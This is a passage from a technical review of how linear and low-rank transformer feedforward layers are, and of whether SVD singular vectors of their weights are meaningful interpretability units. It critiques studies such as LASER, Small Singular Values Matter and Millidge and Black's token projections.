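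This score covers attention as well as the feedforward layer and, more importantly, the stream itself, which every block passes along unchanged. Suppose a block adds a vector one-tenth as long as the stream and wholly unpredictable from it. The identity map then leaves only $0.01/1.01$ of the variance unexplained, so the score is 0.99 even though nothing the block computed was linear. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the incoming stream and scored only what each block added, linearity fell considerably, so their original result is best read as showing how little each block changes the stream. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, they also found a few tokens with very large errors, much like the long tail that Balogh later reported for feedforward layers alone.

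Studies of larger models have replaced only whole blocks, because they aim to make the models smaller. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) replaced a run of consecutive blocks in Llama-2-7B, a quarter of the model, with a single linear map. The map acts on the feedforward output of the last block before the removed ones, while the rest of the residual stream passes through unchanged. Without retraining, the shortened model kept 92.5 per cent of the original's average score over ten benchmarks. This average somewhat overstates how well the method works, since several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing already earns a good part of the original score. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, accuracy fell from 71.3 to 59.4 per cent.

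In the same comparison, a method that deletes blocks and then fine-tunes the rest, with no linear map, kept 90.3 per cent. The removed blocks were therefore largely dispensable, and replacing them successfully with linear maps is weak evidence that the feedforward layers inside them were linear. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) extends the approach to four Llama-type models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, removing seven layers from each. After fine-tuning, its unrestricted linear map gave perplexities 14 to 31 per cent lower than an earlier method with a more restricted map. This result compares two kinds of replacement and also doesn't measure how linear the feedforward layers are. The largest model with a published layer-by-layer test of feedforward layers alone still seems to be Pythia-2.8B, where swapping a layer for a linear map degraded performance by 1.9 to 513 per cent.

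## How many directions does a feedforward layer use?

A feedforward layer that one matrix can approximate might use all 768 directions of the residual stream or only a few. Papers report this number as a rank, but "rank" can mean any of four quantities, which can differ widely for the same layer.

### Four meanings of rank

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A singular value of 0.001 counts the same as one of 10, so rank is not very informative about a trained model. The feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small all have full rank, and nearly all of their singular values are well above zero.

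The decay of the singular values is more informative. If the largest few account for most of the sum of squares, a low-rank matrix comes close to the original entry by entry. But the singular values don't reflect the inputs, which may vary much more along some directions than others. The rank of the activations measures that variation, using the covariance of the recorded vectors instead of the weights. The variation is extremely uneven in GPT-2 small, as noted above. The last measure, the effective rank of the best linear fit, depends on the inputs and on the whole layer, including its activation function.

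A small example separates the four. Take the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose its two input coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The matrix has rank 2, and its singular values, 2 and 1, are of similar size. But 99 per cent of the input variance lies along the first coordinate. The two outputs have variances of $100\times1^2=100$ and $1\times2^2=4$, so a rank-one map that passes on only the first coordinate reproduces 96 per cent of the output variance. By the 90 per cent standard, this full-rank matrix has an effective rank of 1.

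Truncating the SVD of $W$ would keep the second coordinate, which has the larger singular value, and reproduce only 4 per cent of the output variance. The effective rank also depends on the inputs as well as the matrix. If both coordinates had a variance of 1, the better rank-one map would reproduce 80 per cent, and the effective rank would be 2.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression finds the best linear map that writes to at most $k$ directions. Let $A$ be the unrestricted best map, with offset $a$, and let $\Sigma=\mathrm{Cov}[x]$ be the covariance of the inputs. The error that $A$ leaves behind is uncorrelated with the input, so for any other matrix $B$, with its best offset $b$, the squared error splits in two:

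$$E\|\mathrm{FF}(x)-Bx-b\|^2=E\|\mathrm{FF}(x)-Ax-a\|^2+\|(A-B)\,\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F^2.$$

The last term is the sum of the squared entries of $(A-B)\Sigma^{1/2}$, and only this term depends on $B$. Minimising it is the ordinary low-rank approximation problem for $A\Sigma^{1/2}$, which a truncated SVD solves. In practice, one fits $A$, finds the $k$ output directions along which the predictions $Ax$ vary most, and projects each prediction onto them.

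If $\tau_1\ge\tau_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $A\Sigma^{1/2}$, then $\tau_i^2$ is the variance of the predictions along the $i$-th of these directions. The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\tau_1^2+\dots+\tau_k^2\;\ge\;0.9\,\sum_i\tau_i^2.$$

The 90 per cent is a share of what the linear map explains, not of the layer's whole output. A strongly nonlinear layer can therefore have a low effective rank because its small linear part lies along a few directions.

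### One direction or several hundred

Whipp computed this rank for the same 36 layers as in the depth survey and found that layers with similar explained variance can have very different ranks. The table also gives the score of the median output coordinate under the full linear map, a measure that doesn't weight coordinates by their variance.

| Model and layer | Explained variance | Effective rank | Median coordinate |
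|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 3 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 11 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.90 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 193 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.79 | 202 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 0 | 0.92 | 376 | 0.89 |

Whipp divides these layers into two opposite regimes: those dominated by one or a few directions, such as layer 2 of GPT-2 small, and broadly linear ones that need hundreds, such as layer 0 of Pythia-160m. Those two layers do differ in this way, but the groups overlap. Layer 11 of Pythia-160m has an effective rank of only 4, yet it has the highest median coordinate score in the table. Effective rank describes where the predictable variance lies, and a layer can have most of that variance in four directions while remaining close to linear in the others.

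A single output coordinate with a very large variance can produce an effective rank of 1, because its $\tau_1^2$ exceeds the sum of all the other terms. For GPT-2 small, Whipp reports one output coordinate with about 100 times the median variance. That ratio looks too small to explain the result. If the other 767 coordinates all had the median variance, this one would hold only 100/867, or 12 per cent, of the total. If the ratio of 100 were between standard deviations (10,000 between variances), it would hold 93 per cent. A map that predicted this coordinate perfectly and the others with a score of 0.26 would then explain $0.93+0.07\times0.26\approx0.95$ of the variance, which is what Whipp measured for layer 1. So Whipp may have meant standard deviations, though a few other large coordinates could also explain the result. By the same reasoning, the dominant direction in layer 2 would hold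 about 99.5 per cent of the variance.

The source of such a direction is unknown, but it may be a small number of tokens with extremely long vectors, which are common in large language models. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025) reports that the leading singular direction of a linear approximation to a layer predicts where the lengths of these vectors suddenly grow. If a few such tokens account for the variance in layer 2, the rank-one map mostly separates them from all other tokens and carries little information about how the layer treats ordinary text. Repeating the regression without the longest vectors would test this.

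Whipp argues that the dominant direction is also the one that matters to the rest of the model, and that layers of this kind could be compressed to a map of rank close to 1. The evidence for this is weak. Whipp cites a perplexity rise of only 0.77 for layer 2, but the paper's results table lists that figure for layer 1, and it was measured with the full linear map, not a rank-one version. Because explained variance is such a poor predictor of how much a swap raises perplexity, only testing the rank-one map in the model would show whether the claim holds.

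### What a random matrix would look like

The weights themselves raise a different problem, which is deciding which singular values reflect anything the model learned. Before training, the entries are random numbers, and a random matrix has a characteristic spread of singular values. If an $m$ by $n$ matrix, with $m\le n$, has independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then for large matrices almost all singular values fall between

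$$\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\big(1-\sqrt{m/n}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\big(1+\sqrt{m/n}\big).$$

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives these limits and the distribution of singular values between them. In a feedforward matrix with the usual fourfold expansion, $m/n=1/4$, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, and the largest singular value is only three times the smallest. An untrained matrix of this shape therefore already has full rank, with every singular value well away from zero. It also compresses badly, because keeping 90 per cent of the sum of its squared entries requires about three-quarters of its singular directions.

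In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the trained weights of BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B with this law. They treated agreement as a sign of randomness and departures as a sign of learning. As expected, some singular values were above the upper limit. The feedforward matrices of BERT and Pythia also had singular values below the lower limit, as did Llama's gate and up matrices, but Llama's down matrix did not.

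To check whether these directions were related to the text, they compared each singular vector on the input side of a matrix with the principal directions of the activations entering it and looked for the closest match. In layer 10 of BERT, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a match with a dot product above 0.5, whereas random directions in 768 dimensions would give a best match of around 0.12. Vectors from the middle matched much less well. In Pythia, the matches for the largest singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, and those for the smallest appeared only late in training.

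A small singular value can thus result from training. Every direction in a matrix of this shape starts with a sizeable singular value, so training can shrink one to weaken that direction relative to the others. If the inputs vary strongly along that direction, its contribution to the output may still be substantial, as with the first coordinate of the two-by-two example. The matching test doesn't show how often this happens, because it accepts a match with any principal direction, including those with little variance.

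Removing singular values gives more direct evidence. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix by size into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type in Pythia, and measured perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. In the feedforward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle of the range. Ranking directions by singular value therefore misorders their importance at the bottom of the range, even on ordinary text.

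The study also tested BERT on yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from all the matrices except the embeddings barely changed accuracy when done before fine-tuning, but reduced it sharply when done afterwards. The peer-reviewed version of *Small Singular Values Matter* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. The comparison doesn't establish that, because only the model cut before fine-tuning had later training that could repair the damage. A fairer test would give both models the same amount of training after the cut.

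### When cutting rank improves the answers

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that discarding a weight matrix's small singular values could make a model answer questions better. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), replaces one weight matrix in one layer with its truncated SVD and leaves everything else unchanged. They searched over matrices, layers and ranks on a fifth of each dataset, then tested the best choice on the rest.

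Truncating weight matrices to a lower rank raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent on a set of factual questions. Accuracy improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of three models and eight datasets, although Llama 2 gained only two points on the same factual questions. The improvements came mostly from truncating feedforward matrices in later layers, while truncating early ones did harm. Many of the best settings kept less than a fifth of the rank.

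Sharma and colleagues suggested that the small components hold noise, or wrong answers that compete with the right one. Their results show that these components also hold something useful, since truncation raised GPT-J's perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0, and raised the prediction error on the test questions in 6 of the 24 cases. On the questions that truncation fixed, the original model had often answered with a common word such as "the", which is usually a reasonable way to continue a sentence but counts as a wrong answer.

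Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) followed up on this finding in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. In their example, Pythia-1B continues the phrase "Madrid is located in". Truncation cut the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. Some of this rise is automatic, because the probability lost by "the" and "a" is redistributed to other words. Dividing it among them in proportion to their original probabilities would have raised "Spain" to about 0.18, which accounts for a little under half of the gain.

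They also tested a case where the right explanation is known, by training a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a token that had to be inferred from context, and half the time by a fixed "noise" token. The trained model gave each about equal probability, matching the training data. When they removed the second feedforward layer, the model gave the inferred token a probability of about 0.98. The layer had learned a true statistic of the training data, and removing it helped only because using that statistic no longer improved the test score. This explanation fits the LASER results better than noise does, although a two-layer model can't show how much of the effect in GPT-J has the same cause.

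LASER and the work of Staats and colleagues therefore conflict little. Staats and colleagues attribute the difference in results to fine-tuning, but their Pythia experiment found damage without fine-tuning. A simpler explanation is that they measured perplexity after reducing the rank of every matrix of a type, while Sharma and colleagues measured question answering after reducing the rank of one well-chosen matrix. Perplexity rose in both studies.

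Later work on compression mostly provides evidence against choosing directions by singular value alone. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) used training to select which singular values to keep. Its method compressed the attention layers' query and key matrices most and left the feedforward matrices largely intact. When Llama-2-7B was compressed to 80 per cent of its size, selecting singular values freely gave better results on every dataset than keeping the largest ones. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor to LASER that assigns higher ranks to early and late layers and reduces rank most in the middle layers. LASER's gains came from reducing rank in late layers, so which layers can lose rank depends on whether the goal is a smaller model or better answers on one test.

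The clearest comparison is with the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) removed a fifth of the unembedding's rank in several ways. Discarding the smallest singular values increased the prediction error by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than discarding random directions did, which makes the perplexity 1.12 to about 3.5 times as high. Weighting the matrix by the covariance of its inputs first, as reduced-rank regression does, worked much better. No comparable result for feedforward matrices seems to exist, and the unembedding may be unusual because its output feeds straight into the prediction.

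### From compression to explanation

A low effective rank lets a linear map be stored in fewer numbers with little loss on the kind of text used to fit it. A rank-$k$ map between 768-dimensional vectors takes $2\times768\times k$ numbers, against 589,824 for a full matrix, so it saves space only below rank 384. The saving varies between maps. The map for layer 2 of GPT-2 small has an effective rank of 1 and shrinks to 1,536 numbers, while the map for layer 0 of Pythia-160m, at rank 376, shrinks by 2 per cent.

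An explanation also has to include what the directions mean, which the fit doesn't provide. Reduced-rank regression identifies the $k$-dimensional space a map writes to, but when $k > 1$ the map can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways. At rank 1 the input and output directions are unique up to scale, but the input direction is still a list of 768 numbers that may blend many features. A high-rank map can also have a short explanation. The identity map, for example, has full rank and just copies its input.

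## What do the singular vectors of the weight matrices show?

One way to interpret a direction in the residual stream is to translate it into words. The direction has as many coordinates as the vector from which the model predicts the next token, so the unembedding can use it to score every token in the vocabulary. If "senate", "ballot" and "voters" score highest, the direction probably has something to do with politics. Researchers have tried this on the singular vectors of feedforward weight matrices, using only the weights, without any training or text.

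### From a matrix to a list of words

The ungated layer has two weight matrices, each with its own decomposition:

$$W_{\text{in}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\sum_j \tau_j\,p_j q_j^{\top}.$$

Here $v_i$ is a direction that $W_{\text{in}}$ reads from the residual stream, and $u_i$ is the resulting pattern across neurons before the activation function. Similarly, $q_j$ is a pattern across neurons that $W_{\text{out}}$ reads, and $p_j$ is the resulting direction it writes to the residual stream. The singular values are $\sigma_i$ and $\tau_j$. Only $v_i$ and $p_j$ are directions in the residual stream, so the unembedding can map only those two to token scores.

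In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions, and $W_{\text{in}}$ is a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix. To interpret it, one computes the SVD, takes the $v_i$ with the largest singular value, and multiplies it by the unembedding to get about 50,000 scores, one per token. One then judges whether the highest-scoring tokens have anything in common, and repeats this for the other vectors in order of singular value. The steps for $W_{\text{out}}$ are the same, with $p_j$ in place of $v_i$.

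Each pair of singular vectors has an arbitrary sign. Since $(-u)(-v)^{\top}=uv^{\top}$, flipping both vectors leaves the matrix unchanged, and software may return either version. But the flip reverses the token ranking. Inputs can have a positive or negative component along the direction, so both ends of the ranking may carry information, and one has to read both. In one attention head of GPT-2 medium, for example, fire and ice appeared at opposite ends.

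The scores for $p_j$ can be read fairly directly as what writing along $p_j$ would add to the model's token scores if no later layer reacted and the final normalisation did nothing. The link is looser for $v_i$, because the layer reads this direction and doesn't write it. The list for $v_i$ shows which tokens' vectors the layer would respond to. It describes what the layer responds to in practice only if the stream at that depth still or already represents words along the directions the unembedding uses.

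### Hand labels and automatic labels

Millidge and Black (2022) introduced the method in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, an Alignment Forum post based on work at the AI company Conjecture. Geva and colleagues had already projected the output vectors of single neurons to tokens. Millidge and Black thought most neurons gave incoherent lists of tokens and that singular vectors were a better unit, but they compared the two only informally.

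They labelled the first 40 singular directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ by hand in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. The 960 labels took about six hours, or a little over 20 seconds each. A direction counted as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens shared a meaning. They rejected lists that clearly mixed two subjects, and usually rejected doubtful ones too.

The share of interpretable directions rose with depth and was highest around layers 15 to 22. Up to about layer 5, most directions were unreadable, though some picked out numbers, punctuation or adverbs ending in "-ly". Within a layer, the first direction was usually uninformative because its two ends listed the most and least frequent tokens. The next ones were the easiest to read, but by about the hundredth, the lists no longer made sense. Brown, commenting on the post, reported a similar pattern in the image network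 VGG-16, where the top direction tended to encode a fur-like texture common to many classes.

Millidge and Black report that 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in the later layers are highly interpretable. They labelled only the top 40 by hand, so the figure must rest on less systematic inspection for the last ten.

As a control, they ran the procedure on random Gaussian matrices and saw no coherent lists. This rules out the possibility that any direction would appear to have a theme, whether because of the unembedding or a generous reader. But it doesn't show that the singular vectors are special among the directions of a trained matrix. One commenter pointed out that the SVD of a table of word counts by document also gives readable themes, which search engineers used long before transformers. A stricter control would have a reader label both the top 50 singular vectors and random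 mixtures of them, without knowing which is which.

Hand labelling doesn't scale, so Millidge and Black also used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of every feedforward layer in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They prompted it first to say what a list of tokens had in common, then to judge whether the proposed answer fitted the list. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps. The share of interpretable directions ranged from 40 or 50 per cent in some layers to 80 or 90 per cent in others, and again rose somewhat towards the later layers.

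But the automatic labels contradicted the hand labels on the order within a layer. In the hand labels, the first direction was uninformative and interpretability declined further down the list. GPT-3 labelled about 70 to 80 per cent of directions as interpretable at every position from 1 to 30. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency and leave it unexplained. Their prompt may be part of the explanation. Its first worked example is a list of very common words and punctuation marks, including "the" and "and", followed by the answer that most of them are prepositions. That answer is wrong, and it encourages GPT-3 to give a theme to the kind of list that the human labellers rejected as showing only word frequency. The example can't explain why GPT-3's labels also failed to show the later decline. A general tendency to invent themes is a likelier cause of that, and Millidge and Black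 say that their second prompt only partly corrected this tendency.

### Are the vectors well defined?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the individual vectors might not mean anything. If two singular values are equal, the SVD fixes only the plane that the two vectors span, and any rotation within that plane gives an equally valid decomposition:

$$\sigma\,(u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top})=\sigma\,(u_1'v_1'^{\top}+u_2'v_2'^{\top}),$$

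where $u_1'=\cos\theta\,u_1+\sin\theta\,u_2$, $u_2'=-\sin\theta\,u_1+\cos\theta\,u_2$, and the same holds for the $v$'s. If the values are close but not equal, the vectors are unique but fragile. The matrix with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the coordinate axes as its singular vectors. Change the two zeros to 0.005, and the singular vectors turn by 22.5 degrees. A little more training could make such a change, and the labels would change with it.

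Wentworth was looking at a plot for an attention head, in which nearly all the singular values seemed to be about 10 or about 0. The authors replied that the plot was misleading. The matrix has rank 64, and on a logarithmic scale the sudden drop to zero after the 64th value made the earlier values look flat. When the zeros were left out, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none looked close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

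This answers the objection better for that head than for feedforward layers. A feedforward matrix in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 singular values. Even if the largest were 100 times the smallest, neighbouring values would differ by only 0.45 per cent on average, compared with 7.6 per cent for 64 values spread over the same range. The authors say that feedforward spectra follow a power law, which would make the gaps wider between the first few values and progressively narrower further down. The top directions may therefore be stable while those around the hundredth are arbitrary mixtures of their neighbours, and that alone could make the later lists unreadable.

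A readable list of words also doesn't prove that a singular vector is well defined. If several neighbouring singular vectors all concern politics, any mixture of them would produce a list of political words. Comparing a layer's singular vectors between two nearby training checkpoints would show directly how many of the leading vectors stay the same.

### How well the words describe the direction

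Millidge and Black also tried the translation in reverse, projecting a singular vector's top tokens back into the residual stream and comparing the result with the original vector. The cosine similarity was about 0.5, so the tokens accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. They attributed this to noise in the translation and expected better methods to improve it, but much of the direction may also be unrelated to any particular set of words.

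The words a direction translates to may also fail to predict its effect. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model, in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, a preprint from the company Aquin Labs. They split each feedforward output matrix into blocks of columns, covering several hundred neurons each, and took the leading singular vectors of each block. They then added a write direction to the residual stream and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed. If the translation is right, the tokens that gain most should be those the unembedding ranks highest for that direction.

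In layers 0 to 5, the rank correlation between the word list and the effect was about −0.03 to 0.07, so the list barely predicted the effect. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24 and about 0.91 in the last layer, where little except the final normalisation separates the direction from the token scores. The test used one strength of intervention and at most eight short texts. Still, it suggests another explanation for the trend that Millidge and Black found with depth. Directions in early layers may look meaningless only because the unembedding is the wrong tool for interpreting them.

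Deleting a direction tests its role more directly. Millidge and Black removed the "fire" direction from an attention head in layer 22 and gave the model a prompt that called for the word. This lowered the probability of "fire" much more than removing other directions did. Removing the "ice" direction raised it. They add that deleting a direction from a single head or feedforward layer rarely changes the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other layers do similar work.

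### How much of the output the directions carry

Manvi and Tajreen also measured how much a feedforward layer writes along the leading singular directions, which can't be determined from the singular values alone. For a write direction $u$ of unit length and an output $y$, the share is $(u\cdot y)^2/\|y\|^2$. They averaged this over 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text and subtracted the average for a random direction. In the five layers they report figures for, directions from the SVD of the whole output matrix carried 1.2 to 1.6 per cent each. In four of those layers, directions from the SVD of separate blocks carried 10.7 to 17.2 per cent each, and in the last layer there was no difference. They conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises the layer's actual output poorly.

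The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because singular vectors of one matrix are perpendicular and those of different blocks need not be. With the default block width of 512 neurons, the 9,216 neurons form 18 blocks, and two directions from each make 36. The shares of 36 perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so their average can't exceed 2.8 per cent. The average for the block directions is higher, so many of them must point roughly the same way, and their shares include the same part of the output more than once. The top 36 of the whole matrix's 2,304 directions together carry roughly 45 to 60 per cent of the layer's output, which leaves about half of it outside the part of the spectrum that people usually read.

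### Choosing the directions by their effect on a task

Size is one way of choosing which singular directions to look at. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, a NeurIPS paper, instead trained a model to choose those that matter for a particular task. They worked with GPT-2 small and decomposed the attention matrices as well as both feedforward matrices in every block. To include the constant offsets, they appended a 1 to each input vector and added the offset to the matrix as an extra row, which turns the offset into an ordinary weight. In their convention, with vectors as rows,

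$$[1,\,x]\begin{pmatrix} b\\ W\end{pmatrix}=xW+b.$$

They took the SVD of this larger matrix and gave each singular direction a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. A direction with $m_i=1$ works as usual. With $m_i=0$ it doesn't disappear (except in the matrices that compute attention scores) but receives its input from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered text with a different right answer. Values in between mix the two. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the mask values to minimise

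$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\sum_i m_i.$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's, which is zero if the predictions are identical. The second term is a penalty for every direction that stays in use.

The three tasks have short, predictable answers. The first is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". The second is to supply "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person, and the third is to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. Exact match in the table appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked model gives the same answer as the original.

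| Task | Directions kept | Divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object ("Mary") | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% (79%) |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |
| "He" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% (77%) |

The pronoun result is strong. The result for years is weaker because the masked model agrees with the original on only a third of the prompts, though many different years are correct, so a different answer is not necessarily wrong. Ahmad and colleagues describe the masks as leaving only a handful of directions active per layer, but their percentages imply many more. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions in the matrices they decomposed, about half of them in feedforward layers. Keeping 8.7 per cent leaves about 3,200, or about 270 per block, and even the mask for the pronoun task leaves about 100 per block.

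The small percentages cover only the kept directions, which are those that have to change when the answer changes. The rest of the model is still in use. The corrupted prompt shares most of its wording and grammar with the original, so the masked directions carry everything the two prompts have in common.

The learned selections reproduced the original predictions better than the same method did with the largest singular directions or with random ones. This is further evidence that singular value is a poor guide to importance, but weaker evidence that singular vectors are the right units, because all three selections draw on the same set of vectors. There would be a reason to prefer singular vectors if masks trained in the same way over single neurons, or over a randomly rotated set of directions, needed many more units to reach the same divergence. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they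 have no formal justification for linking singular directions to separate subroutines.

One of their examples shows that a clear word list can mislead. In an attention head in the last layer, the leading direction has the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her" and an unusually large singular value of 22. It was about equally active when the right pronoun was "he" (0.755) and when it was "she" (0.774), and training reduced its mask value almost to zero, even though the list suggests that it helps choose between the two pronouns. A direction in another head, with nearly the same words and a singular value of 9, averaged −0.27 for "he" and 0.65 for "she", and its mask value stayed at 1.

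Ahmad and colleagues assign functions only to directions in attention heads, including these. For feedforward layers, they show only which directions the masks keep, not what those directions do.

### The neurons in between

An attention head has no nonlinear function between the matrix that reads from the residual stream and the matrix that writes to it, so one can multiply the two and decompose the product. Each singular component then pairs a direction the head reads with a direction it writes. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when and why such vectors should match features. A feedforward layer has an activation function between its two matrices, so their product doesn't capture what the layer computes.

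Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, propose that singular vectors are the natural parts of feedforward layers. Their method, Native Network Anatomy, splits a layer's weight matrices into rank-one pieces called detector-effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly a second vector contributes to the output. A companion measure, Subspace Contribution Analysis, estimates each piece's direct causal effect on the model's predictions. On GPT-2 family models, they report finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, while remaining faithful to the weights. ICML 2026 chose the paper as a spotlight, a distinction for the top 2.2 per cent of submissions (Heidelberg University, *ICML 2026*, 2026).

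It would be very useful to find a unit that detects something in the residual stream and writes a response back to it, but a single weight matrix gives only half of such a unit. The vector $v_i$ reads from the stream and $p_j$ writes to it, while their partners $u_i$ and $q_j$ are patterns across neurons. The path from $v_i$ to $p_j$ goes through the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and mixes the patterns.

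Two ReLU neurons are enough to show this. Take a two-dimensional stream, no offsets, and

$$W_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input singular directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ are the two coordinates of the input. The first coordinate, $x_1$, drives both neurons equally, in the pattern $(1,1)$. The second, $x_2$, drives them in opposite directions, in the pattern $(1,-1)$. $W_{\text{out}}$ has exactly these two patterns as its input directions, a closer match than one could expect in a trained model. It writes the first to output coordinate 1 and the second to output coordinate 2. The singular values in each matrix are 2.8 and 1.4, far enough apart that Wentworth's objection does not apply. Without the ReLU, the layer would multiply $x_1$ by 8 and $x_2$ by 2 and keep them separate.

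With the ReLU, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $(0,2)$ if $x_1=1$, by $(2,1)$ if $x_1=0$, and not at all if $x_1=-1$. When $x_1=0$, raising $x_2$ to 1 produces the pattern $(1,-1)$, the ReLU turns the negative entry into zero, and the remaining $(1,0)$ is an equal mixture of $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. So the second input direction now affects both output directions, by amounts that depend on $x_1$.

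Now compare a layer whose neurons each read one coordinate and write one coordinate:

$$W_{\text{in}}=W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}2\sqrt2&0\\0&\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}.$$

It has the same read directions as the first layer, the same write directions and the same singular values, and even the product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ is the same. Its word lists would be identical. But it computes a different function:

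| Input | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (8, 2) | (8, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

The two singular directions are independent units in the second layer but not in the first. Neither the word lists nor the singular values show this difference.

The same holds for layers of any size. The read directions $v_i$ and the values $\sigma_i$ depend only on $W_{\text{in}}^{\top}W_{\text{in}}$, which stays the same if we replace $W_{\text{in}}$ with $RW_{\text{in}}$ for any orthogonal matrix $R$. As in the example, this replacement generally changes what the layer computes, even if we also change $W_{\text{out}}$ to undo it. The singular vectors on the stream side therefore carry no information about the neurons, which determine where the layer is nonlinear.

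The frozen-gate map shows what happens to the pairing in a full-sized layer. Written in terms of the two decompositions, its matrix is

$$W_{\text{out}}\,G(x)\,W_{\text{in}}=\sum_{i,j}\tau_j\,\sigma_i\,\big(q_j^{\top}G(x)\,u_i\big)\,p_j v_i^{\top}.$$

The factor in brackets measures how strongly read direction $i$ connects to write direction $j$. In GPT-2 medium there are about a million such factors, and they can all change from one token to the next because $G(x)$ does. If $G(x)$ were the same multiple of the identity for every input, the factors would be fixed, but even then a read direction would connect to only one write direction only if its $u_i$ coincided with one of the $q_j$.

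An SVD with all its terms reproduces any matrix exactly, even one with random weights, so fidelity to the weights is not evidence that the model uses the components as units. This limits what the claim of faithfulness in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* can support. The speed advantage is plausible because an SVD needs no training run, but it is not evidence that the components are right.

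Measuring contributions to the output doesn't settle the matter either. On the output side, one can split the layer's effect exactly. If $h$ is the hidden vector after the activation function, then

$$W_{\text{out}}h=\sum_j \tau_j\,(q_j\cdot h)\,p_j,$$

and each term has a definite direct effect on every token's score, once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed. The terms add up to the true total, but so do the terms for any other complete set of perpendicular directions in the hidden space, including the neurons themselves. And because $q_j\cdot h$ is a weighted sum over all the neurons, a large contribution from $p_j$ doesn't identify what in the residual stream caused it.

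Gated layers have a form of the same difficulty, which Manvi and Tajreen encountered in Gemma-2-2B. The singular directions of the raw up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$ failed their tests. The directions passed only when the researchers multiplied each row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by that neuron's average gate value, or made a similar correction, before taking the SVD. Like the average Jacobian for the ungated layer, the correction adds average information about the nonlinear function that the raw weights lack, but it can't represent how the gates vary from token to token.

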